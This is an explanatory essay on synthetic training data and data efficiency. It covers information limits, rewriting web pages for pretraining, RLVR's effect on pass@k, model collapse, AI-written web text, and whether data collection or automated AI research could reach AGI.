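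François Chollet also wants to combine the two, using neural networks to guide a search for short programs that solve a new problem. Vahdati and colleagues connect his work with the view that AGI needs different architectures, not larger models. But their survey of 82 approaches to ARC's puzzles doesn't favour any one design. Scores for program search, neural networks and mixtures of the two all fell by a factor of two to three between the first and second versions of the test. They took this as a sign of fundamental limits, and noted that the best system had scored only 13% on a preview of the third version. Astra has since solved nearly all of the full third version with a better harness.

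Some recent systems already combine neural networks with symbolic programs. When Claude Opus 5 writes hundreds of scripts to analyse a game, a neural network produces symbolic programs and a computer runs them exactly. Marcus and Chollet could fairly cite this as support for their view. But the programs run in the harness, and the network that writes them is still a conventional language model, so this is weak evidence that the network itself has to change.

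Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, is less critical of present models. He has said that developers should scale them as far as possible because they will be at least a major part of an AGI, but that one or two more breakthroughs may be needed. He cites weaknesses including continual learning, long-term planning and inconsistent performance across tasks. On this view, the transformer could remain as one component of a larger system.

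Many researchers share some version of these doubts. In a survey that the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence published in 2025, 76% of 475 respondents said that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. The survey predates the most capable current models, and respondents could have given the same answer for very different reasons. Someone who wants to give transformers a better way to update their weights would answer the same way as someone who thinks no system can learn to be intelligent from data.

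## What synthetic data can add

The usual objection to synthetic data is that a model can't teach itself what it doesn't know. The firm with the cost workbook has too few examples for its assistant to learn from, so its supplier might have the assistant write 10,000 workbooks, divide the shared costs in each one and train on the results. But if the assistant didn't already know the house rule, the new workbooks wouldn't contain it, because everything in them would come from the assistant.

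### What a model can get from its own output

Suppose the assistant has narrowed the firm's rule for dividing shared costs down to three possibilities, and assigns a 50% chance to headcount, 25% to floor space and 25% to revenue. About half of the invented workbooks then use headcount, and a quarter use each of the others. A model trained on them would learn the same odds at best. The uncertainty, measured as the average of −log₂ p weighted by p, is 1.5 bits both before and after training.

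The general result is called the data processing inequality. Li, Sun and Deng (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis*, apply it to repeated rounds of training. Let X be the truth about the task and Zₜ the model after t rounds. The mutual information I(X; Zₜ) is the number of bits by which knowing the model reduces uncertainty about the truth. If each round's training data come only from the previous model, then:

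I(X; Zₜ₊₁) ≤ I(X; Zₜ)

Randomness in the model's output doesn't help, because a random number carries no information about the firm's accounts. In practice, each round of training on model output also loses some information, so repeated rounds can end in model collapse. Li and colleagues saw a similar decline in a judge model that trained on its own verdicts. The answers stayed the same, but the model accepted fewer every round and eventually rejected nearly all of them.

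Now suppose an accountant compares one of the headcount workbooks with last month's correct totals. If they match, no uncertainty is left. If they don't, floor space and revenue are equally likely, which leaves 1 bit. Each outcome has a 50% chance, so the average uncertainty falls from 1.5 bits to 0.5, and the check has supplied 1 bit. If S is any signal from outside the model, the limit becomes:

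I(X; Zₜ₊₁) ≤ I(X; Zₜ) + I(X; S | Zₜ)

The added term is the information in the signal that the model doesn't already have. A checker, a simulator or a stronger teacher can supply it. This is an upper limit, so training may capture less, and the signal can run out. For example, if floor space and revenue give the same totals in every month the firm has finished, inventing more workbooks won't show which is right.

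The inequality also does not account for the computation needed to use information. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of AlphaZero, which learned chess by playing against itself. The rules of chess already determine which positions are winning, so in the formal sense its games contained no new information. But AlphaZero still needed thousands of hours of computation on specialised chips to find a good strategy, and megabytes of weights to store it.

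Finzi and colleagues propose a measure called epiplexity, the amount of structure that a learner with limited computation can extract from data. They tried it on cellular automata, which are rows or grids of cells that all change together according to a fixed rule. They trained a language model to predict what a row of 64 cells would become after 48 steps. Under rule 15 the pattern was periodic, and the model quickly learned all of it. Under rule 30 the result looked random, and the model made no progress. Rule 54 produced a mixture of order and disorder, and the model kept improving throughout training. The three programs are about equally short and use the same amount of computation, so the value of generated data depends heavily on the program that generates it.

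### Rewriting web pages

One way to make synthetic text for pretraining is to have a language model rewrite existing web pages, for example as clear encyclopedia-style articles or sets of questions and answers. This had become the dominant method by 2025, according to *BeyondWeb* (2025), a report by the data-curation company DatologyAI. The report lists Kimi K2, Qwen-2.5, Grok and GPT-5 among the models whose developers had reported using the method or benefiting from it, but doesn't say how much of their training data was made this way.

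DatologyAI's 8-billion-parameter model needed only 23.2 billion tokens to match a model trained on 180 billion tokens of RedPajama, a lightly filtered web collection. Some of this 7.7-fold reduction comes from choosing better pages, because DatologyAI rewrote a high-quality selection from a different collection. The company also sells this service. A smaller experiment, with billion-parameter models each trained on 20 billion tokens, gives a fairer idea of what rewriting adds.

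| Training text | Average score on 14 tests |
|---|---|
| 10 billion tokens of web text, read twice | 45.5% |
| 20 billion tokens of web text, read once | 46.2% |
| 10 billion tokens of web text, plus summaries of it | 46.7% |
| 10 billion tokens of web text, plus rewritten versions of it | 49.2% |

Rewriting text helped much more than doubling the amount of it. The summaries suggest that part of the benefit comes from having more information per token. Format probably matters too, since less than 2.7% of web text is conversational and chat models are often used to answer questions.

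The model that did the rewriting was trained on far more than 20 billion tokens, so it might also have added facts that the original pages left out. *BeyondWeb* acknowledges this problem in a related test, where a model continued pages instead of rewriting them. However, rewriters with more than 3 billion parameters produced only slightly better training text than smaller ones. If the gain came mainly from the rewriter's own knowledge, its size would probably matter more.

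*Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (Kang, Ardalani and colleagues, 2025) compared several kinds of generated text by training over 1,000 models. When the training budget was large, models trained on one-third rewritten web pages and two-thirds ordinary web text reached the same loss five to ten times faster than models trained on web text alone. Training on rewritten pages alone was no faster than training on web text. Models trained only on "textbooks", which a model wrote from a few keywords rather than a source page, did notably worse than those trained on web text. However, a mixture containing one-third textbooks overtook web text alone after about 20 billion tokens.

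Kang and colleagues can't fully explain why mixtures work best. Web text covers more of the words in the test documents, yet it did worse alone than in a mixture, so coverage can't be the only factor. They started with unfiltered pages, so some of the gain may again come from cleaning up bad writing. The largest models in the study had 3 billion parameters, and the results suggest that larger ones would benefit less.

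These savings also leave out the text used to train the model that rewrites the data. If a student model needs one-seventh as many tokens because another model rewrote them, the two together are still not seven times closer to a child's efficiency, because the rewriter first had to learn from an enormous corpus. The same is true of any stronger teacher model.

### Writing new documents from related ones

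Synthetic Bootstrapped Pretraining removes the teacher. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic bootstrapped pretraining*, start with a fixed collection of documents and a model trained only on that collection. The method has three steps:

1. Find pairs of related documents in the collection, such as the paper that introduced the transformer and a program that implements it.
2. Train the model further to write one document of a pair when given the other.
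3. Give the model documents from the collection, have it write new ones, and train a fresh model on the real and generated text together.

The generated documents are more than paraphrases. Given a forum post about good coffee houses in San Diego, the model wrote an essay about espresso machines and beans. Yang and colleagues argue that the model has to infer the idea two documents share before it can write one from the other. Ordinary pretraining treats every document separately, so it makes little use of these connections.

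They compared this method with repeating the real text 20 times and with training on many more real documents. All the models had 3 billion parameters, and those in the same column were trained on the same total number of tokens.

| Training text | Score, 200 billion tokens in total | Score, 1 trillion tokens in total |
|---|---|---|
| Real text, repeated 20 times | 47.66% | 55.35% |
| Real and generated text | 49.98% | 56.19% |
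| Much more real text | 53.20% | 57.08% |

In the smaller run, the generated text recovered 42% of the improvement that 20 times more real text would have brought. In the larger run it recovered 48%, but the comparison model had only about ten times more real text because the researchers had run out of unique documents. The larger run's gains were also small. On held-out web text, the generated documents recovered only a sixth of the improvement in perplexity, which is the number of equally likely options that would make the next token as hard to predict.

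About 15% of the generated documents in the smaller run and 9% in the larger run contained factual errors, compared with 2% of real documents. The models still did better on tests of knowledge, so the benefit of the additional training evidently outweighed the harm from the errors.

Since no other language model wrote any of the text, this is good evidence that computation can make information already in a collection more useful. But the comparison matched the number of training tokens without counting the computation used to write the extra documents. Every run also used the same training settings, and the baseline might have improved with much stronger weight decay, which helped a lot when Kim and colleagues trained repeatedly on limited text. Even the smaller run started with 10 billion tokens, about 25 times what the most avid reader in Frank's range encounters by age 20.

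### Patterns with no words in them

Training data don't have to contain language. In *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata*, Lee, Han and colleagues (2026) trained transformers on moving patterns before training them on text. Each pattern was a 12 by 12 grid of cells, each in one of ten states. A tiny neural network with random weights determined each cell's next state from its current state and those of its eight neighbours.

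Each sequence of grids used a different random network, so memorising the rule for one sequence did not help with the others. To predict what came next, the model had to infer the rule from the earlier grids, which is a form of in-context learning. The researchers discarded the most repetitive sequences, which they identified by how much a standard compression program could shrink them.

After 164 million tokens of these patterns, the models trained on ordinary text, mathematics or code. They ended with up to 6% lower perplexity than models that had trained on the same material from the start, and reached a given perplexity up to 1.6 times faster. The patterns even worked better than a first stage of 1.6 billion tokens of web text. In that comparison, the models then trained on 9 billion tokens of web text, so another 1.6 billion could add little that was new.

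The effect on reasoning tests was mixed. With 32 attempts at each problem in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the share solved rose from 36.6% to 37.9%. On BigBench-Lite, a set of varied tasks, it rose from 25.9% to 36.5% with four attempts. There was no significant gain on a programming test.

The grids contain no facts about the world, so the models must have learned something more general from them. Lee and colleagues found that most of the benefit was in the attention layers, which relate each token to earlier ones. They hope that models will eventually do nearly all their pretraining on such data and then learn language from a small, carefully chosen collection of text. Pretraining would then play the role that evolution plays in the theory that it gave people a good way of learning rather than a store of knowledge. A 1.6-fold saving is a very small step towards that goal,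 but it came from changing only the training data of an ordinary transformer.

### Attempts that a program can check

A model's own checked attempts are synthetic data too. Patel sees RLVR this way in *The data black hole at the center of AI*. Rejection sampling, the simplest way to use these attempts, keeps the correct ones and trains the model on them as if they were expert demonstrations. RLVR also uses the wrong attempts, by making them less likely.

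Suppose the model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt. The probability that at least one of k independent attempts succeeds is:

1 − (1 − p)^k

| Success rate per attempt | At least one success in 8 attempts | At least one success in 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 57% | over 99.9% |
| 1% | 7.7% | over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 0.8% | 63% |
| 0.01% | 0.08% | 9.5% |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |

At a success rate of 0.1%, a thousand attempts produce at least one correct solution 63% of the time. The checker finds it, and training on it makes similar solutions more likely, so the next success should come sooner. With a success rate of zero, no number of attempts is enough, because the checker can only recognise a correct solution, not write one.

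During training, a model often makes only 8 or 16 attempts at a problem before it is updated. With eight attempts and a success rate of 0.1%, the problem would have to come up about 125 times, on average, before the model solved it once. Many versions of RLVR score each attempt against the average for its group, so the model learns nothing when every attempt in the group fails. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a book of lessons from reinforcement learning, describes a run in which the reward stayed at zero for 156 steps because the task was far too hard for the model.

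Starting with easier tasks can solve this. *Training Reasoning Models in Simulation to Natively Use Real Robots* (2026) describes a model that initially succeeded in about 2% of attempts at short simulated tasks, 0.4% of attempts at longer ones, and almost no attempts at most tasks in another benchmark. The researchers trained it on the short tasks first, then added harder ones once it had learned enough skills to succeed at them occasionally.

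When successes are rare, most checks also provide very little information. A yes-or-no check supplies at most 1 bit, and only if both answers are equally likely. At a success rate of 0.1%, it supplies about 0.011 bits on average, so it takes about 88 checks to get one bit. This helps explain why models need so many attempts at hard problems. Li and colleagues point out that such a bit can still be very useful, because the checker accepts any correct answer however the model phrases it. What the model learns is therefore less tied to one example than what it would learn from a demonstration.

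Self-play automatically matches the difficulty of training to the learner's ability. A chess program that plays against a copy of itself has an opponent of equal strength, which improves as it does, and the rules determine who won. Most office work has no opponent and no fixed rules for judging the result. *Tool-R0* (2026) tries to provide a substitute by training language models to use software tools on tasks that a model invents, with no human examples. The approach worked, but small models soon stopped improving, while larger ones improved more slowly and for longer. Some invented tasks passed the automatic checks but were poor training material.

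### New abilities or more reliable old ones

Researchers disagree about whether RLVR teaches a model to solve new problems or only makes it better at problems it could already sometimes solve. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue for the second view in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. They measured pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. Models trained with RLVR did better than their base models with one attempt, but the base models overtook them on every benchmark when both had tens or hundreds of attempts.

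A small example shows how both can be true. Suppose a base model solves problem A in 10% of attempts and problem B in 2%. Its average score is 6%, but with 256 attempts at each, it will almost certainly solve both. Training then raises its success rate on A to 80% and lowers it on B to zero. The average score is now 40%, but the model can solve only A.

Lucky guesses could have inflated the base models' results, so Yue and colleagues read the models' reasoning on some of the hardest problems. On GSM8K, a base model had answered 25 such problems correctly, and for 24 of them at least one attempt contained valid reasoning. The base models also already assigned fairly high probability to the solutions that RLVR models produced. By contrast, training on a stronger model's solutions let student models solve new problems, as one would expect if the teacher supplies outside information.

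Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) reply in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* that a falling pass@256 can hide real gains. If a model solves a problem once in eight attempts, its chance of solving it in 256 is already almost 100%, so further training on that problem can barely improve pass@256. But that training narrows the range of solutions the model tries, which can leave it unable to solve other problems. Between the 5th and 20th pass through the training problems, pass@1 on two harder benchmarks rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

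Chen and colleagues also tracked problems that the base model had failed 256 times in a row. RLVR made some of them solvable, but it made a larger number of previously solvable problems unsolvable. When the researchers updated the model only on problems with no success in eight attempts, pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult benchmarks. Those attempts included no correct answers to reinforce, so the training must have worked by making wrong answers less likely.

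But 256 failures don't prove that a problem was impossible for the base model. A model with a 0.1% success rate would fail 256 times in a row 77% of the time. No finite number of attempts can distinguish a very rare ability from a missing one, so pass@k alone can't settle the argument.

The distinction also matters less when a problem has many steps. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) uses the same arithmetic as LeCun's argument about accumulating errors. A model that gets each step right half the time solves a ten-step problem about once in a thousand attempts. If training on shorter problems raises its accuracy to 90% per step, it solves the same problem 35% of the time. It has learned no new kind of step, but it can now solve a problem that was practically out of reach. A model could produce a new mathematical proof in the same way.

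Other studies suggest that the answer depends on how developers train the model. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) found that reinforcement learning mainly sharpened existing abilities if the model had already studied worked solutions to the same questions, but raised both pass@1 and pass@32 when applied directly to a partly pretrained model. However, Yue and colleagues sometimes needed hundreds of attempts before the base model overtook the trained one, so 32 may be too few to rule this out. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) argues that going beyond the base model takes something extra, such as a stronger teacher, practice on easier tasks first, search or tools. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) found that RLVR improved arithmetic by changing which answers the model gives, with little change in how it represents errors internally.

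Most of the detailed evidence comes from fairly small open models trained on mathematics and code, so we can infer little from it about the effects of much longer training at the leading laboratories. Which measure is more useful to users depends on whether they can check answers automatically. A mathematician with a program that verifies proofs can use a model that is right once in 256 attempts, but a firm with no such program for its cost workbook would have to find the one correct version itself, and would be better off with the more reliable model.

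## When synthetic data makes models worse

A model that trains on its own unchecked output can get worse with every round, which researchers call model collapse. Its output may become less varied, contain more errors or both. How much it degrades depends on what else is in the training data.

### A hundred heights

Suppose a statistician fits a normal distribution, or bell curve, to the heights of 100 people by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the mean and variance that make those heights most probable. The statistician then discards the real heights, draws 100 new ones at random from the fitted curve, fits another curve to those, and repeats.

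On average, each new curve is slightly too narrow. The fitted mean sits in the middle of the sample, so the points are closer to it than to the true mean. For n points, the expected variance of the fit is (n − 1)/n times that of the curve they came from. With 100 points, the expected loss is 1% a round, so after t rounds:

expected variance = 0.99^t × original variance

On average, 37% of the variance is left after 100 rounds. A few runs in which the variance happened to grow pull up this average, so most runs end with less, typically about 13%.

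Unusual people disappear first. In the original population, about one person in 370 is more than three standard deviations from the average height. Once the variance has fallen to 37% of its original value, with the average unchanged, such a person appears about once in 1.4 million draws. The share of people within one original standard deviation of the average rises from 68% to 90%, so someone who checked only ordinary cases might not notice a problem.

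Dividing by n − 1 instead of n removes the bias, but *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) proved that the variance still falls to zero eventually. It does so because random changes multiply. If the variance halves in one round and grows by half in the next, only three quarters is left. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) points out that biased estimates speed up collapse. In this example, dividing by n roughly doubles the typical loss of variance, from 1% a round to 2%.

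Facts can disappear in the same way. If one web page in a million mentions a fact, a random sample of a million pages has a 37% chance of missing it. A model trained only on a sample that misses the fact can't learn it, and neither can later models trained only on that model's output.

### Throwing the original data away, or keeping it

Shumailov and colleagues also gave the first prominent demonstration of collapse in language models. They fine-tuned OPT-125m, a small model from Meta, on Wikipedia articles. The model then generated a continuation for each 64-token block of the articles, which produced a new data set of the same size. They fine-tuned the next model on that output and repeated the process. In one version they kept none of the original text after the first round, and in another they mixed in a random 10% of it each round.

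Models trained without the original text got worse at predicting real articles, although they still learned part of the task. Models trained with a tenth of the original text got only slightly worse. Over successive rounds of training, the output contained more text to which the first model assigned a high probability, along with some passages that it would never have produced. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the first model trained on generated text placed a St Peter's Basilica in Buenos Aires. The generated text had probably lost some variety before any retraining began, because it was produced with beam search, which looks for the most probable continuations.

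Developers normally keep their old data when they train a new model. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) tested what difference this makes. They trained small transformers, with 9 million to 125 million parameters, on simple children's stories. Each model generated as many stories as the original collection contained, and the researchers then trained the next model from scratch. The loss rose every round when the new stories replaced the old ones, but stayed the same or fell when the researchers added them to all the earlier stories. The larger amount of data explains only part of this difference, because models trained on equally large collections of purely generated stories still got worse, though more slowly.

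They also proved a version of this result for linear regression, where a model predicts a number from a weighted sum of its inputs. If the first model has an error of e₁, the error after t rounds is:

- t × e₁ if each round's data replace the last
- (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/t²) × e₁ if the data accumulate

After 100 rounds, the squared error is 100 times the original if each round's data replace the previous round's, but only 1.63 times if the data accumulate. When they accumulate, the newest data make up 1/t of the total at round t, so their noise adds 1/t² of the original squared error. The total error therefore never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64, times the original.

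*Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) notes that too much accumulated synthetic data can leave the final model worse than one trained on real data alone, even if the error stops growing. In Gerstgrasser and colleagues' tests on pictures of faces, the error kept rising slowly even when the original data was kept in training, and details such as glasses disappeared. The "real" stories in their text experiment came from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so that experiment began with synthetic data from much stronger models, which did no obvious harm.

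### How much generated data a mixture can take

Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Strong Model Collapse*, reached a more worrying conclusion. They showed that even if only 1% of the training data is synthetic, adding more data in the same proportions eventually stops helping. In a simple form of their regression model, the error is approximately:

σ²d/n + p²c²

Here σ² is the noise in the data, d is the number of weights to learn, n is the number of examples, p is the share of examples that are synthetic, and c² measures how far the synthetic examples differ from the truth. More data shrinks the left-hand term but not the right-hand one.

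At a share of 1%, however, the right-hand term is a ten-thousandth of c². If σ² and c² are equal, that term becomes as large as the ordinary error only when there are 10,000 examples per weight, compared with 16 at a share of 25%.

The formula also implies that synthetic data can help. With σ² = 1 and ten real examples per weight, the error is about 0.1. Adding the same number of synthetic examples halves that to 0.05 but adds c²/4, so the total error falls if c² is below about 0.2. With 1,000 real examples per weight, c² would have to be below 0.002. Synthetic data should therefore help most where real data is scarce, and would have to be much more accurate to help where real data is plentiful.

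Dohmatob and colleagues also tested language models on simple stories. Moderate amounts of generated text slowed the improvement from more data but didn't stop it, although the researchers expected that it eventually would. When the training text was entirely synthetic, larger, deeper models did better at first, but shallower ones overtook them at around 30 billion tokens.

This theory counts any data that differ from the test data as synthetic, including text written by people on another subject. It also treats every difference as an error, but a clear rewrite of a confusing page may be better training material than the original. That could be why models learned faster from Kang and colleagues' mixtures of web pages and rewritten pages than from web pages alone.

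### Which results apply to real training

Some of the dispute is about what "model collapse" means. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, read 28 papers on the subject and found eight definitions. In one study, an image model's error doubled within five rounds and then levelled off. The researchers who ran it called this collapse because the error had grown at all, while Gerstgrasser and colleagues took the levelling off as evidence against collapse.

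Schaeffer and colleagues argue that in real pretraining, data sets grow, filtering improves, and new text is added to old. Discarding all the data after each round is therefore a poor model of pretraining, and keeping the old data is a better one. Laboratories also have copies of the web from before chatbots were common. The least certain condition is the share of human text in future training sets, which is falling.

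They also point out that collapse from sampling alone is extremely slow with large data sets. In the height example, the expected loss is 1/n a round, so a million heights would take about a million rounds to lose what 100 heights lose in 100. But this calculation assumes each model fits its data perfectly. Shumailov and colleagues list two other sources of error, networks that can't represent the data exactly and training that doesn't find the best weights, and a larger sample doesn't remove either.

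Schaeffer and colleagues expect models to lose some rare material, though they can't say how much or how quickly. They expect no catastrophic rise in average error. Their view seems the most reasonable reading of the evidence.

Developers can also check generated data before training on it. *Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification* (2026) cites experiments in which models trained on a checked selection of generated data did better than models trained on the unchecked data, and in some settings better than models trained on the full human-written set. Most collapse experiments include no such check, so they are weak evidence about RLVR, in which a program checks every attempt. But checking can't restore rare kinds of examples that the model has stopped producing.

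### Machine-written text on the web

Unchecked text can still get into pretraining through the web. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) sampled 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl, a public archive that supplies many training sets. It estimates that in August 2026, 24% of pages with at least 500 characters of text contained text that AI had written or edited. The share has risen by about eight percentage points a year since early 2025.

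Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, found signs of AI in 10% of English pages in July 2026, while Visokay and colleagues put the figure for English-only pages at 33% a month later. Both groups used the same detector, but Bestvater and colleagues reported the share of pages it flagged, whereas Visokay and colleagues corrected for its mistakes, used a second detector on English text and left out very short pages. These differences may explain much of the gap, but neither estimate can be treated as precise while they differ by a factor of three.

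The share is higher among new pages. Bestvater and colleagues found signs of AI in over a third of pages published since ChatGPT's release. Axios' *AI writing hasn't overwhelmed the web yet* (2025) reports that AI-written and human-written articles had been about equally common since November 2024, according to a count by the company Graphite.

A model's training text may contain less AI text than the web does. According to Visokay and colleagues, AI text appears on 28% of pages on the least connected sites but only 12% on the most connected ones, and on about 6% of pages on .edu and .gov sites. Developers also filter what they collect, though not perfectly. Some website owners run software that traps crawlers in endless pages of nonsense. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) reproduced the filters behind the FineWeb collection and found that they kept 3% of the archived pages from one such tool.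 One page had reached the released collection, and the language filter had classified its nonsense as English with 98.5% confidence. Fluent but false text is presumably harder to catch.

None of these studies measured whether machine-written pages have made later models worse. Visokay and colleagues predict that future models will write less like people and more like earlier models. Models have continued to improve as the share of machine-written pages has grown, so there has been no general collapse, but they could still have lost rare knowledge that developers seldom test. Researchers at Imperial College London, the Internet Archive and Stanford found that AI text covers a narrower range of meanings and is more positive, according to The Decoder's *Researchers find AI text is making the internet more uniform*.

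A direct test would be to train two models with the same recipe, one on a recent web crawl and the other on that crawl without the pages that detectors flag as AI-generated, and then ask both about obscure subjects. Patel and Han, writing for the Dwarkesh Podcast, say a crucial question is whether synthetic data can expand a body of text without hurting performance, but they didn't test any synthetic data themselves.

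### Faster progress where a program can check

Checked synthetic data is much safer, so developers have an incentive to generate data mainly for tasks with a reliable checker, such as mathematics and programming. For tasks that depend on judgement, people or another model must assess the answers, and both make mistakes.

Suppose a judge approves 90% of good business plans and 10% of bad ones. If a fraction p of a model's plans are good, the share of good plans among those the judge approves is:

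0.9p / (0.9p + 0.1(1 − p))

| Good answers before checking | After a perfect checker | After the fallible judge |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100% | 90% |
| 10% | 100% | 50% |
| 1% | 100% | 8% |

The judge works well if the model is already good at the task. If only one plan in a hundred is good, most of the approved plans are bad, and training on them would teach the model to repeat the mistakes the judge missed. With a perfect checker, even a model that rarely succeeds can produce clean training data.

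This unevenness would matter less if skill in mathematics and code carried over to other work. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) says that what models learn from reinforcement learning still generalises only to a fairly limited extent. Its example is AI research, where there is plenty of data on writing code but much less on research taste, such as knowing which experiment is worth running. If generalisation stays this limited, developers may have to record researchers' screens or build practice tasks for most parts of the job.

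This is an assessment of the field. A controlled experiment would be better evidence if it trained a model further on checkable tasks alone and had experts grade its work on tasks that can't be checked, before and after the training. Developers' spending is weaker evidence. Forethought cites reports that OpenAI hired former investment bankers to build financial models as demonstrations. The hiring suggests that training on mathematics and code hadn't taught the skill well enough, though demonstrations might have been the cheapest way to teach it.

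Some of the apparent unevenness may also come from measurement, since a program can score thousands of mathematical answers overnight, while progress in business judgement is harder to measure. The boundary between tasks that are easy and hard to score isn't fixed, as the K2 Team already trains with verifiers on some office work.

### Two gaps

Synthetic data can narrow the gap between AI and people in how well they do a task while widening the gap in how much data they need to learn it.

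AlphaStar learned to play *StarCraft II* by imitating human games and then generating its own through self-play. The table compares its experience with the 23 years of practice a person could have by age 35, using the lower of the two estimates of how much it played against itself.

| Stage of training | Total years of play | Ratio to the person |
|---|---|---|
| After imitating human games | 18 | 0.8 |
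| After self-play | about 13,300 | about 580 |

Self-play narrowed the performance gap by making AlphaStar strong enough to compete with professionals. It also increased the program's experience from 0.8 times a human player's to about 580 times. Counting only recorded human games, which keeps the ratio at 0.8, is useful to a developer who is short of human data, but it doesn't show how slowly the program learned from its own games.

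Synthetic data could widen the efficiency gap for the firm with the cost workbook without narrowing the performance gap, because 10,000 unchecked workbooks wouldn't teach the assistant the house rule.

New ideas may create the same difficulty in AI research. According to Forethought, today's models mastered the transformer from millions of blog posts, tutorials and programs, not from the paper that introduced it. If an AI system invents a technique of similar importance, that material won't exist. A few AI-written papers wouldn't be enough, so developers may have to generate a large and varied collection of examples before the next model can use the technique well. This could close the performance gap, but developers would have to repeat the process for each major new technique until models can learn from fewer examples.

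## Whether AGI requires human-like data efficiency

Developers might reach AGI without first working out how people learn from so little data. They could collect training data for every task that matters, in which case inefficient learning would make AGI more expensive but not prevent it. Or they could train AI systems to do AI research and have those systems find a better way of learning. The first approach could satisfy only a definition of AGI based on performance, while the second, if it worked, could also satisfy one based on learning.

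### Data for every office task

Anthropic researchers Sholto Douglas and Trenton Bricken argued for collecting training data for every task on the Dwarkesh Podcast in May 2025. Douglas said that existing algorithms could automate white-collar work without further improvement, "provided you have enough of the right kinds of data". Bricken thought this would be worthwhile even if developers had to "hand spoon every single task to the model", because the salaries at stake are so large. Douglas thought AI that could replace an office worker was very likely within two years and almost certain within five.

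Douglas would ideally pretrain a model on recordings of every screen in America. Such a model might occasionally succeed at long tasks with results that are easy to judge, such as building a working website that people like, and reinforcement learning could then train it further. Patel objected that longer tasks need more computation before the model gets any feedback. Bricken replied that people practise the hard parts of a task separately, and that models could do this too once they had mastered the basics. Douglas accepted that some fields would still be slow, such as biology, where a model has to wait for cells to grow.

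In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel explains why developers can afford such waste. Nobody would train a person who had to read all the public code on GitHub to become a competent programmer, but developers can spread the cost of training a model over billions of sessions. If data for a skill cost $10 million and customers use the skill a billion times, the data cost one cent per use. The firm with the cost workbook has far fewer uses to spread the cost over. If recordings of its house rule cost $100,000 and the firm uses them for one workbook a month for ten years, the data cost over $800 per workbook.

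Developers already spend heavily on this kind of data. Mercor, a company that hires experts to write examples and grade models' answers, had annualized revenue of $2 billion by July 2026, twice the figure four months earlier, according to Outlook Business' *AI Training Startup Mercor Aims to Double Valuation to $20 Bn*. It paid contractors more than $4 million a day. About 91% of its revenue in the first half of the year came from companies that build AI models, according to The Information, as cited by the Chinese technology site Zhidongxi (2026). PYMNTS's *Mercor Raises $750 Million for AI Training Platform* (2026) reports that investors valued the company at $20 billion in November.

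Practice environments for reinforcement learning are another large expense. Teaching a model to use a computer takes a lot of routine programming, such as building copies of existing websites, so laboratories outsource much of it, according to the AI industry newsletter SemiAnalysis. Shafaq News, citing TechCrunch, reports that Anthropic's leaders have discussed spending over $1 billion on such environments in a year.

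These sums are small beside the wages of office workers. Mercor's $2 billion would pay only 20,000 people earning $100,000 each. Douglas's economic argument looks sound, though the spending doesn't show how much office work the data now cover. Foody (2026) says in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* that demand for specialised knowledge "compounds" as models improve and that every job will need its own agents. He runs Mercor, so he has an interest in saying so. But if he's right, better models aren't learning new jobs by themselves, and developers will have to keep paying for data.

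### Work that keeps changing

Covering the most common tasks in an occupation takes the least data, and the amount needed rises quickly after that. Suppose an occupation involves a million kinds of task, where the second most common comes up half as often as the most common, the third a third as often, and so on. Data on the thousand most common would cover 52% of the work. Ten thousand would cover 68%, and covering 90% would take about 237,000. The frequencies of English words roughly follow this pattern, but it is only a guess that those of office tasks do.

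Developers would need data on far fewer kinds of task if training a model on one task also taught it similar ones. Douglas expected this to happen. When models were the size of GPT-2, developers got much better results by fine-tuning them for particular tasks, but by GPT-4, broad training had produced a model that generalised better than the small specialised models. He thought reinforcement learning would likewise generalise better as developers put more computation into it. Bricken conceded that reinforcement learning wasn't generalising very well at the time, and Forethought still considered its generalisation fairly limited in September 2026.

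Some jobs also keep producing tasks that nobody has recorded. Patel distinguishes predictable jobs, such as bank teller and travel agent, from jobs that involve unfamiliar problems every day, such as software engineering. He would bet that demand for human software engineers will be higher in 2028 than it is now, largely because AI makes them more useful.

Developers could keep collecting data as the work changes. On the podcast, Douglas pointed out that models could be a thousand times less efficient than people at learning and still improve quickly, if each model learned from the work of all its copies. A thousand copies doing the same job would together gain a thousand years of experience in a year.

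Covering every task could work for a new tax form, because thousands of copies of an AI system would encounter it in the same month, but not for a new house rule at one firm, which only that firm's assistant would see. The approach therefore fails where work is both new and local. Under the Forecasting Research Institute's definition, it could still reach AGI if such work makes up no more than a tenth of any occupation, but nobody seems to have measured that share.

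### Leaving the problem to automated researchers

According to Patel, the laboratories' plan for jobs that keep changing is to automate AI research first, then have the automated researchers solve the efficiency problem. Forethought makes a detailed case that a shortage of data wouldn't stop this plan:

1. AI systems can match human researchers at AI research while still learning inefficiently.
2. Software then improves faster and faster, without more chips or more data.
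3. The automated researchers find a way to learn from as little real-world data as people need.
4. That way of learning also works on ordinary jobs, even though they developed it on digital tasks.
5. Developers can gather enough data on most jobs within months.

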